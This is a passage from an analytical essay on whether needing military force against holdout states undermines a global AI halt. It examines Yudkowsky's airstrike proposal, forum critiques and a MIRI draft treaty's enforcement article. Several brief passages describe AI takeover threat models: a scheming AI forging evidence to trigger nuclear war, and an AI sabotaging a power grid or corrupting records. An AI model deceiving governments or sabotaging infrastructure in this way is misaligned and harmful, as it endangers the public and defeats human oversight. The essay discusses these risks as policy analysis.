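# Whether needing military enforcement undermines the case for a global AI halt

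## The objection and the reply, set out as arguments

A global AI halt is an international ban on developing artificial intelligence beyond a set level. Its supporters mainly want to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think nobody could control it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban ASI. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argued in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that Britain should ban ASI at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere.

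Several supporters of a halt accept that if a country refused to comply, other states might have to stop it by force as a last resort. Critics take this as a reason to reject the whole proposal. Supporters answer that the world already limits the spread of nuclear weapons in much the same way.

### Why a halt has to reach every country

Much of the detailed writing in favour of a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries did not, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Eliezer Yudkowsky,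 MIRI's co-founder, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that even if data centers were legal only in Iceland, they could still produce the system that kills people on the other side of the planet. The campaign group PauseAI argues that no country or company will risk its competitive position by stopping for long while others carry on.

The proposed limits work mainly through hardware. Large AI models are trained on thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Owners would also have to move any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly $500,000 worth in 2025, into facilities open to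 inspectors. New chips should be easier to track than old ones. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft points out that most new chips are Nvidia designs, which the company TSMC manufactures on machines from a single supplier, ASML.

A cap on computation becomes less effective if the same amount of computation produces more capable models every year, and so far it has. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen threefold each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The draft's two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, so a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would fall below the monitored range in a little over four years at the slow rate and a little over one year at the fast rate. This is why the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, a measure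 that Scher and colleagues admit is controversial.

Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy of a model has been deleted. The plan therefore aims to prevent dangerous models from being trained.

All of this assumes states that cooperate, or at least pretend to. A holdout state is one that refuses to join the halt, leaves it or openly breaks it, and goes on developing AI. Such a state acts openly, so better inspections don't help; Scher and colleagues say their own detection methods "do not prevent overt violations". A holdout can also do harm without coming close to building ASI. MIRI's governance team, in a post on non-party states (those that have not joined), expects some researchers to move there and firms there to undercut competitors who bear the cost of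 the rules. It expects those competitors to lobby their own governments to stay out of the agreement. Party states that doubt anyone can stop the holdout may drop the agreement and start racing themselves. The most worrying holdout might be a former party, because the team expects the parties to own most of the world's AI chips.

### The objection

Put in steps, the critics' argument runs like this:

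1. A halt achieves its purpose only if someone stops every holdout state.
2. Nothing short of military force will stop some of them.
3. Threatening military force against sovereign states is worse than the risk from AI that the halt would reduce.
4. So governments should reject the halt.

The objection is a reductio ad absurdum, or close to one. A reductio assumes the opponent's position and derives a consequence that nobody can accept. In mathematics the consequence is a contradiction, which proves the assumption false. Here it is a policy that most people find intolerable, so supporters of a halt can still accept it. Yudkowsky does accept it, and in 2023 he called for willingness to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

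Supporters who would rather not follow Yudkowsky need to reject only one premise, because the conclusion depends on all of them. They could challenge the premise that someone must stop every holdout, though it comes largely from the supporters themselves. It can mean that a halt with a holdout is incomplete or that such a halt is worthless, and the objection needs the second reading. If a halt by the United States and China alone would gain a couple of years, and those years are worth having, a government could back the halt, refuse to bomb anyone and accept that the arrangement may one day fail.

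Supporters of a halt dispute the prediction that some states will yield only to force. Browne thinks no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that leaders who understood the danger would want to sign, out of fear for their own lives. MIRI's governance team adds that a coalition in control of chip production could keep hardware from most holdouts. None of them can guarantee that every state would comply without force, though, and the book's website grants that military force "may be required" against a state determined to proceed.

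The claim that the threat is worse than the danger lumps together very different acts. It does not distinguish threatening a strike from carrying one out, or threatening a country without nuclear weapons from threatening China, which has them.

Critics also disagree among themselves about what is wrong with the threat. Some expect it to add more expected harm from war than it removes from AI catastrophe, where expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by its damage. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* gave the press version of this objection, in which an American or Chinese airstrike on a data center in the other country would simply start a war. The result of the comparison depends heavily on the odds one starts with. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they say many experts accept, is far too high.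 The book's website treats building ASI as suicide. A critic who starts from one chance in ten thousand can do the same calculation and reach the opposite conclusion.

Other critics would object even if the threat would do more good than harm. The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Lawyers find preventive force, used against a danger that may arise later, much harder to justify than pre-emptive force, used against an attack about to happen, and bombing a half-built data center looks preventive. A state that never signed the agreement has also broken no promise. On this view, if that state is training a large model for medical research, for example, outsiders wrong it by threatening to bomb it, however sincere their fear.

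The remaining version of the objection is that a holdout may not believe the threat of force. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish it, and it works only on someone who expects the punishment. The Internet Governance Project, a group sceptical of AI regulation, argues in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) that complying governments would have no way to enforce a pause on governments "of sufficient size and power". Barnett takes the worry seriously, and lists leaders' unwillingness to use force among the ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI. But Barnett also suggests that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI development would be frightened enough to carry out the threat. This version of the objection doesn't require war to be worse than AI, because a holdout that doesn't believe the threat is free to carry on. War becomes a danger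 again if the threat is sincere and the holdout mistakes it for a bluff.

### The reply from parity

Supporters have an answer that avoids all of this arithmetic. It appeals to nonproliferation, the effort to stop a weapon or technology from spreading to more states or groups:

1. Most governments, and most critics of a halt, accept the nonproliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.
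2. Nonproliferation rests on coercion.
3. So resting on coercion cannot disqualify a halt.

The book's website cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as evidence that a treaty with this kind of enforcement already has precedent. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* makes a broader argument. It opens with P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue ultimately depends on a gun, for people who keep refusing to pay. Yudkowsky concedes that the proposed treaty is "an invocation of force", but argues that force under law differs from banditry because people can predict and avoid it. He also cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, since they spread more slowly than many people in the 1940s and 1950s feared, and slowing them did not take a world dictatorship.

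Strictly, parity between the two cases shows only that, in one respect, either both are acceptable or neither is. The argument therefore has no force against a pacifist who rejects both, and it doesn't show whether a halt is wise. It is strongest against the objection that coercing states is wrong in itself. It doesn't change the estimates of harm or make a threat against Beijing more credible.

The reply also depends on what "coercion" means. In the broad sense, it means making a state comply by threatening or imposing harm of any kind, from lost trade to bombing. The objection is only to military enforcement, which uses or threatens armed force, and not to measures such as visa bans. But the claim that nonproliferation rests on coercion is easiest to accept in the broad sense, which includes sanctions. If the meaning shifts between the premise and the conclusion, the reply justifies only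 sanctions, which the objection doesn't dispute.

MIRI's governance team cites two precedents that illustrate the problem. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. Iran's nuclear program suffered repeated sabotage, which is much closer to armed force. Writing on AI agreements has mostly considered milder responses. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the existing literature proposes that violations lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, or that the parties jointly hold keys that can switch off one another's AI infrastructure.

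"Rests on" is also ambiguous. The strike on Iran shows that one state used force in the name of nonproliferation, but it doesn't show that the treaty would have collapsed otherwise. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August 2026 opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, credits American power with doing far more than the treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But much of that power is a promise to defend allies, most of which stopped short of building them because they believed the United States would keep it. That promise is different from sanctions or bombing, and it is hard to see what would serve the same purpose for AI.

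Even if nonproliferation depends to some extent on armed force, the amount of force matters. Someone can accept that tax law is ultimately enforced by prison and still oppose a tax that could be collected only by jailing a tenth of the population. Similarly, if halting AI took far more force than preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, the fact that both rely on force would do little to support a halt.

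It might well take more. The nuclear regime has had failures. The Free Beacon counts four new nuclear-armed states since the treaty began with five, yet many people still think the treaty worth having. Supporters of an AI halt believe a single failure could kill everybody, so they couldn't tolerate four. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* doubted that coercion would scale to a technology with large commercial incentives, which nuclear weapons lack. Muhammad Amir, in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026), accepts nuclear arms control as a model for writing rules but not for enforcing them. Amir argues that inspectors can walk through a hall of uranium centrifuges, but data, algorithms and talent are spread across the world economy.

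Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, attributes the difference between nuclear agreements and an AI halt to what each side hopes to gain. Some nuclear agreements rest partly on both sides accepting that they are roughly equal and equally vulnerable. A country that expects a lasting monopoly from winning the AI race has no such reason to hold back.

However, so few companies can make the necessary chips that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies could deny a newcomer the means to build a frontier model long before anyone discussed military strikes. Barnett warns that this advantage shrinks as chips spread and training gets cheaper, so the amount of force a halt needs may depend on when it starts.

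### What the cases test

Many of these disagreements are factual, and some can be checked against the record. Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal and the 2025 draft agreement show how much force supporters are asking for, and against whom. The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helps show whether the best-known regime depends on force or on something milder. The bans on chemical and biological weapons help show whether states will accept and keep to a prohibition without much military enforcement.

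Iraq's history between 1981 and 2003 includes a bombed reactor, forced inspections and a mistaken war, so it tests both what force can achieve and how wrong its users can be about the target. Iran was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it was bombed in 2025, so its case tests whether force upholds such a regime or gives its members a reason to leave. Relations between the United States and China can be used to examine whether one nuclear power would believe a threat of military enforcement from another. History can't settle the claim about expected harm, because that claim depends on the probabilities of a war and of an AI catastrophe, which people will have to estimate.

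## Yudkowsky's call to be willing to strike data centers

Eliezer Yudkowsky made military enforcement a public issue with an essay in TIME on 29 March 2023. The signatories of an open letter had just asked AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing but too little, so he didn't sign.

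Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI models. They would also track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap over the years as training became more efficient. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology, without text from the internet and not to the point where it starts talking or planning. He would drop this exception if it complicated the ban.

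The passage on force drew most of the attention. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

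These demands follow from beliefs that few people hold so firmly. Yudkowsky expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, calling this "the obvious thing that would happen". He thought that learning to build one safely could easily take thirty years, and that nobody would survive a failed first attempt. If he is right, even a nuclear war would be a lesser disaster, because some people would survive it.

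### What he denied and what he conceded

Two days later, in a note now attached to the TIME essay, Yudkowsky denied having proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign and said he meant conventional ones. The nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the other country, and he confirmed that the coalition should strike even a nuclear power that had threatened to retaliate. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

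Vice's headline that he preferred nuclear war to advanced AI was therefore close to accurate, since he did rank the two dangers that way. He did not want anyone to launch a nuclear weapon, though he had given people some reason to think he did. In a podcast earlier that year, he had wondered aloud how the world might get to a treaty under which the United States and China "would both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if Russia built too large a cluster. He later retracted the remark.

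Yudkowsky also explained why he wanted governments to be so blunt. Suppose Britain, the United States and China believe that a large Russian cluster might kill everyone, while Russia has promised to answer any attack with nuclear weapons. If Russia assumes the allies will back down, it keeps building, the allies bomb the cluster, and a war starts that neither side expected. Clear warnings might prevent that war. He added that the warnings would be just as important if the cluster were harmless.

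Yudkowsky is right that a government that has decided to use force should make its intentions clear, but this is true whether or not the decision was a good one, so the argument can't support the policy itself. Clear words also help only if Russia can tell a sincere warning from a bluff, and a bluffing government would use the same words.

Yudkowsky's main concession was that most international agreements, including those on nuclear nonproliferation, bind only their signatories, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare that it would strike a country that had signed nothing. He offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought Israel had been right to attack but rejected the precedent because the attack was unlawful and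 no treaty had authorized it. The commenter knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-signatory unless the non-signatory attacks first, as in NATO's promise of collective defence. Osirak shows that one government was willing to bomb a facility it feared, not that many governments would agree in writing to do so. The 2025 agreement had to address how to treat non-parties.

Yudkowsky didn't expect any of this to happen. He called it a last resort that humanity probably didn't have. But he thought it was impossible to get every country to join voluntarily, while a coalition prepared to strike non-members would be extraordinary but possible.

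### Four arguments against brinkmanship

The most detailed criticism came from titotal (2023), a pseudonymous member of the same forum, in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The post appeared the day before Yudkowsky's denial. In it, titotal correctly took him to mean that governments should threaten to bomb data centers in nuclear-armed countries, and offered to edit the post if that reading was wrong. titotal granted that the policy might make sense for someone nearly certain of doom, but addressed the argument to the majority who are not.

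In titotal's scenario, Xi Jinping becomes convinced that AI is about to threaten human survival. He gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb data centers in Silicon Valley. titotal puts the chance that Washington would comply at less than 1%, because American leaders would suspect a bluff. They would also expect surrender to invite further ultimatums from China and others, so giving in might make war more likely than refusing would. They would probably speed up AI research in the hope of finding a defence against nuclear weapons, and hide data centers where bombs couldn't reach them. By the deadline, China would have raised the risk of nuclear war without reducing the risk from AI, and would have to back down or attack.

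A commenter called RobertM replied that the coalition in Yudkowsky's proposal isn't trying to extort anything. Its only demand is that no data center exceed a certain size. The example is also unfair because China asks the United States to stop alone, whereas members of a halt would already have stopped and would be asking the holdout to accept the same limit. That makes the threat look much less like an attempt to gain an advantage.

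titotal responded by comparing two treaties, identical except that one includes a policy of bombing data centers in nuclear-armed countries. They differ, titotal argued, only if such a country starts building clusters, and then everyone is back at the ultimatum. This leaves out deterrence, because the policy might stop the country from starting. But it would have to believe the threat, and a nuclear-armed government that has already refused to join has good reasons for doubt.

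titotal allowed for one exception. If an AI from a cluster the size of GPT-4's had already killed millions of people, both sides might regard large clusters as "super-nukes", and the threat might work. RobertM, for his part, thought it unlikely that governments in today's world would read the coalition's intentions correctly. So the two agree on more than their tone suggests. The argument holds against threatening a nuclear power that doesn't share the fear. It is much weaker if the holdout can't retaliate, or if everyone has just watched an AI disaster.

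titotal next points out that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have many other options. It could spend trillions on making AI safe and put the best people in every field to work on it. It could sanction a holdout, cut off its supply of chips and try to cut its internet access. The danger from AI would then be lower than it is today, so there would be less to gain from threatening war.

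Several commenters replied that even if most countries were frightened, some might not be. Larks observed that the world takes murder seriously and still needs police. Daniel_Eth expected governments to start with polite requests, move on to diplomacy, sanctions and military threats, and strike only as a last resort. Yudkowsky would add that money can't replace the halt if safety research needs decades, because a country that refused to halt would spend those decades building AI.

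Supporters are right that a holdout might remain, but titotal's point about the size of the benefit still holds. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% today, and a halt without any threat of force would cut it to 2%, then bombing the last holdout can remove at most two percentage points. A government should weigh those two points against the risk of war, rather than the 10% that supporters quote, which is the risk with no halt at all.

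titotal's moral argument uses a hypothetical in which Uganda, a poor country, builds an AI for medical research to cure a disease that afflicts its people. Countries that have no treaty with Uganda order it to stop, and bomb it when it refuses. titotal considers this wrong even if those countries try to compensate Uganda in other ways.

Yudkowsky's possible exception for biology might cover the project, although he was ready to give up that exception. RobertM replied more generally that nobody may force others to play Russian roulette, even in pursuit of some unrelated benefit, and that running cutting-edge AI research would be much the same if experts agreed on a 10% risk of extinction. This is a good answer to the complaint that Uganda never signed, because the people it endangers never consented to the risk.

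But a 10% risk from AI development as a whole doesn't imply a 10% risk from one cluster in Uganda. titotal thinks the chance that any single cluster causes an apocalypse is minuscule. If that's right, the comparison with roulette fails, and the argument holds unless the outsiders can show that the particular data center is dangerous. Even then, Uganda has a claim to compensation, and perhaps to the medical research it gave up.

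titotal's last argument is that a scheming AI might want a nuclear war. If governments have promised to fight over GPU clusters, it need not build any. It only has to convince the world that Russia is hiding some, with a disinformation campaign like the claims about weapons of mass destruction that preceded the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

RobertM answered that in such a world humanity has already lost, and that the AI would lose a great deal in a nuclear exchange. Daniel_Eth doubted that an AI able to outwit all of humanity would need a nuclear war at all. Both assume the AI is already superhuman, but a much weaker one could forge evidence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could have taken down the American power grid and put hard-to-find errors into official records if it had run loose or fallen into the wrong hands. An AI like that might be able to deceive an intelligence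 agency even if it could not defeat humanity.

Governments can plant or misread evidence themselves, so the argument doesn't depend on a scheming AI. In *bruce's Shortform*, bruce asked which superpower Yudkowsky would trust to identify a rogue data center, and worried that countries would use the policy to advance their own interests. Even Daniel_Eth, who defended using force against holdouts, acknowledged that governments have used false claims about such weapons as a pretext for immoral wars. This argument holds up best of the four, because agreeing that AI is dangerous doesn't make intelligence about data centers more reliable.

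### Whether force stands behind treaties at all

Some commenters under titotal's post thought the outcry was misplaced. RedStateBlueState wrote that Yudkowsky was only describing how a treaty is enforced, and that treaties are sometimes, perhaps always, backed by force. Another commenter, dsj, disagreed, writing that most treaties have no threat of war behind them and that countries usually comply because they expect others to respond to a violation by breaking the agreement too or imposing economic sanctions.

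dsj is right about treaties in general. Nobody expects an air raid for breaking a fishing agreement. But breaking the agreement in return is an odd punishment in the case of an AI halt. If China resumed training and the United States responded by doing the same, the two would have restarted the race they had agreed to end. The prospect might deter a government that expects to lose the race, or to die in it, but not one that expects to win. Sanctions would be left, and they may work too slowly against a training run that takes months.

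Larks made the broadest claim, that a veiled threat of violence is the foundation of basically all law and that Yudkowsky was "just unusually honest about this". David Mathers replied that this argument would justify state violence in response to any threat, whereas titotal had objected to one particular use of it. Mathers is right that accepting police in general doesn't settle which laws are worth using violence to enforce.

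UriKatz, writing in May, argued that a treaty could rule out starting a nuclear war over AI under any circumstances and still have plenty of other ways to enforce its terms. The drawback is that a nuclear-armed holdout would then know that threatening to retaliate was enough to keep the coalition away. UriKatz also argued that AI research is more likely to continue somewhere than to wipe out humanity, a point that applies to conventional strikes as much as to nuclear ones. A coalition that threatens strikes, hoping never to carry them out, may therefore have its threat tested even if the danger was never real.

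### Force that people can predict and avoid

Yudkowsky's outlook changed little over the next three years. A Lawfare review of his book with Nate Soares described his pessimism as stable since 2022. In April 2026 he returned to the subject of force in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Some of his opponents argued that anyone who really believed AI would cause human extinction should favour such attacks.

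Yudkowsky answered that private violence wouldn't work. If one researcher or company disappeared, others would buy the same chips and carry on, and shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly. He argued that preventing those deaths would require a rule that applied everywhere, which only governments could enforce.

Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful force from banditry. In a well-run state, he argues, force comes from a short list of sources and follows rules that almost anyone can learn. He wants the force behind his treaty to be equally "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

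In a note to his 2023 TIME essay, Yudkowsky wrote that threatening force and never having to use it was not very different morally from using it. He conceded that George Orwell, who in his view cared more about how many people actually died, had a point. By 2026 he had moved closer to Orwell's position and hoped for a law that would need little actual force.

Yudkowsky was still willing to strike a nuclear power. In his new example, North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He says the United States and China should tell North Korea, sincerely, that they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because that "wouldn't end well for them", but he thinks the strike should go ahead despite the risk. This is an easier case than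 the Russian one he used in 2023, because a nuclear war with Russia would also end badly for the coalition.

Yudkowsky again argued for plain warnings, citing the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read polite British messages himself and took their soft wording for weakness. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* disputed this, saying that Hitler relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop. According to the commenter, Ribbentrop had convinced himself that Britain was bluffing, and he had the London embassy supply translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. If the commenter is right, blunter messages might have made no difference, because the people receiving them had already decided what to believe.

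### Law without a world state

The comparison with domestic law works up to a point. A coalition could publish its limit and a deadline, so that every government knew what would lead to a strike and could avoid one by not building the data center. The falling cap in the 2023 proposal complicates this somewhat, since a cluster might be legal when a country ordered it and illegal by the time it opened, but publishing the schedule years ahead would mostly solve that.

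However, the Chinese ultimatum in titotal's example is also predictable and avoidable, because China states its demand, deadline and targets. The same is true of a gangster's threats if he sends every shopkeeper a price list. Yudkowsky grants that predictable force can be terribly unjust, and gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest. His distinction separates orderly force from chaotic force, but it doesn't show that the people using orderly force have any right to use it.

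Under domestic law, police may make an arrest, but an independent court usually decides whether the suspect broke the law. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the governments that want to bomb the data center would also assess the evidence against it. The United Nations Security Council could decide instead, but each of its five permanent members has nuclear weapons and a veto, so it could authorise an attack on Uganda but not on Russia.

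Police can also usually overpower the people they arrest. Larks described the force behind domestic law as "irresistible", which is largely why states seldom have to use much of it. A suspect surrounded by armed officers normally gives up. But a nuclear-armed country that refused to comply could destroy the cities of the countries trying to enforce the rule, and both sides would know it.

The holdouts' lack of consent is less of a problem than it seems. Hardly anyone has personally agreed to the tax code, and someone who rejects property law can still be jailed for burglary. But citizens of a decent state have some say in changing its laws, and they get courts and public services in return for obeying them. A coalition could similarly offer holdouts a seat at the negotiations, the same limits as everyone else, and a share in the benefits of permitted AI. If it offered none of this, its rule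 would look much more like the strong giving orders to the weak.

Two commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* questioned whether states are the right source of predictable force. One cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament's use of force drew its legitimacy from norms that the king was violating. Another, who lives in Russia, wrote that laws there are deliberately so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets the government punish anyone it likes and call it the rule of law. People can't avoid punishment under such laws by behaving well. The parties to a halt could create the same problem by writing a vague ban on "dangerous" AI and deciding later whom it covered. A numerical limit on computation is cruder, but governments can tell whether they are complying with it.

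Yudkowsky could better justify strikes as defence of others than as law enforcement. If a man is building a bomb in his garage and there are no police, his neighbours may stop him even though he has agreed to nothing. This justification doesn't depend on a world state or the man's consent, but it does require good evidence that the bomb is real and that nothing gentler will work. The neighbours' case is much weaker if he has only bought the garage, and the case for preventive strikes on half-built data centers is weak for the same reason.

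### Whether states would enforce it

Another forum writer, who agreed with Yudkowsky about private violence, replied that international law can't prevent extinction either, because states ignore it when their interests diverge sharply enough. Examples are North Korea's breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Russia's attacks on Ukraine. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in return for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed part of the country in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and no outside army came to stop it.

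The North Korean example is less damaging than it sounds, because the country first tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after signing the treaty. A delay that long would be valuable to supporters of a halt if they used the time well. Neither the United States nor Britain had promised to fight for Ukraine. Its case shows that written assurances alone don't protect a country, which is close to Yudkowsky's own reason for wanting the threat of force stated in advance.

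The reply's more serious complaint is that the likely enforcers have a poor record of following through. Governments tend to announce the strongest possible commitment, retreat part of the way and declare success. A holdout that has watched them do this for years won't take an AI treaty seriously. Iran is a counterexample, since sanctions on it lasted for decades and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the strike is weak evidence of what Washington would do to a country that had them.

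The writer thinks everybody probably loses the race to ASI, but argues that governments act on the payoffs they perceive, and many of them see a prize that would make the winner safe from retaliation. A threat of airstrikes has to outweigh that prize. The writer also expects no scientific consensus on the danger until it is too late to act. Yudkowsky's coalition may not need a consensus, since governments have their own reasons for alarm and can act while scientists still disagree. But it needs leaders frightened enough to risk a war, and in 2023 Yudkowsky didn't expect to see them.

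The last difficulty is finding the data centers, since an airstrike is useful only against a known site. Uranium enrichment needs specialised plants that give off detectable signals, but the writer suggests that a country like Russia could spread AI training across tens of thousands of ordinary servers in many places. A commenter doubted that this would work, because training depends on very fast connections between chips, and an effort that used anything close to 1% of the world's processors would be easy to notice. The commenter is probably right about the largest models for now, but as training becomes more efficient, more of it will fit into buildings that look like ordinary offices.

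## The 2025 draft agreement and its article on military action

Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare it would strike a country that had signed no agreement. In November 2025 his colleagues at MIRI put such a declaration into a draft treaty (Scher et al.). The treaty has fifteen articles, each with notes, and Article XII sets out when members may use force to stop someone else's AI project.

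The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10²².

An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can adopt a proposal only if both agree. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries, acting together, to bring in nearly every other country. Article XII covers states that stay out and members that cheat.

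### What Article XII permits

The article calls its measures "Protective Actions". Any party may take one on its own, without a prior vote, if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing ASI in breach of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to. The target need not be a party to the agreement. The draft doesn't define credible evidence, so each government would judge its own evidence.

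That government would not have to prove that the target is trying to build ASI, because under Article II anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is presumed to be doing so. The presumption is understandable, since inspectors can verify chip counts but not intentions, but it also covers projects that nobody thinks dangerous. In titotal's example, Uganda trains an AI for medical research. Uganda could request one of the draft's exemptions for medical technology only if it were a member, because Article I reserves supervised AI work for members. If it were not a member, a training run above 10²⁴ operations would count as an attempt to build ASI.

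On a strict reading, the article would also allow military action against an unapproved training run just above 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can finish in about a week. Scher and colleagues think models of this size have so far been harmless. The article's requirement that any action be "necessary and proportionate" should protect such a project, but the government considering an attack would decide whether the attack met that requirement.

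Protective Actions are a last resort, normally preceded by economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But a party may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and that exception could easily become the norm. A thousand H100s, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks at half their peak speed, which is faster than any visa ban works. The gentler measures could work only if the coalition notices the data center during construction. However, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025 without causing a global catastrophe, so one more run just over the limit would hardly be an emergency in the ordinary sense.

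If the gentler measures fail, the article permits cyberattacks that sabotage AI development, the seizure of chips, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and the physical disabling of particular facilities. MIRI's governance team describes cyberattacks as coming before seizure or destruction, but the article doesn't require that order. It also doesn't limit military action to conventional weapons, a point Yudkowsky had to clarify two days after his TIME essay. The notes mention "narrowly targeted airstrikes", so the omission is probably an oversight.

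Several paragraphs limit what the attacker may do. It must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not permanently occupy or annex territory, or use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims. States don't always obey clauses like these. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey act in Cyprus with the sole aim of restoring the island's constitutional settlement. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there.

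The attacker must also publish a statement, at the start or "as soon as security permits", that explains the purpose of the action, identifies the activities and assets under attack, and commits the attacker to stop once certain conditions hold. An action must end as soon as the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. This is one of the better parts of the draft, because a government that mistakes the bombing for the start of an invasion has strong reason to retaliate with full force, but may hold back if it knows how to make the bombing stop.

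The parties promise not to treat a "measured" action of this kind as a provocation or aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the offender, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it. But the Council works by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. In a nearly identical version, *Article XII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Council also had to report to a conference of all the parties, which might at least have embarrassed a superpower that had acted wrongly. The November text has no such conference.

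The draft gives a member under suspicion a chance to respond before anyone acts. The member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, and if the Council calls for an inspection, it must open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can force governments to do so. The draft gives non-parties no comparable right to answer.

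### A state that leaves

Article XV lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same clause, with 90 days' notice. The AI draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must hand over or permanently disable all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. After withdrawal, the state remains subject to Protective Actions if credible evidence shows that it is working toward ASI.

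A country that withdraws to build ASI won't dismantle its data centers when it leaves. The clause could still give early warning, because a departing state that keeps its chips has shown its intentions, perhaps months before it can do anything dangerous with them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than any withdrawal clause they could readily find. As a precedent for pursuing a former member, they cite the UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. Those sanctions involved no bombing, and Scher and colleagues concede in the notes to Article XV that they didn't work.

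The same notes describe milder ways to deal with a defector. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that let either side shut them down for good. Manufacturers could build chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Governments could put the most important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate them. The draft mentions remote deactivation as one possible monitoring tool but doesn't require it. Making remote deactivation compulsory looks like the most useful change to the text for anyone who wants to avoid an airstrike on a former member.

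### Why the authors made force explicit

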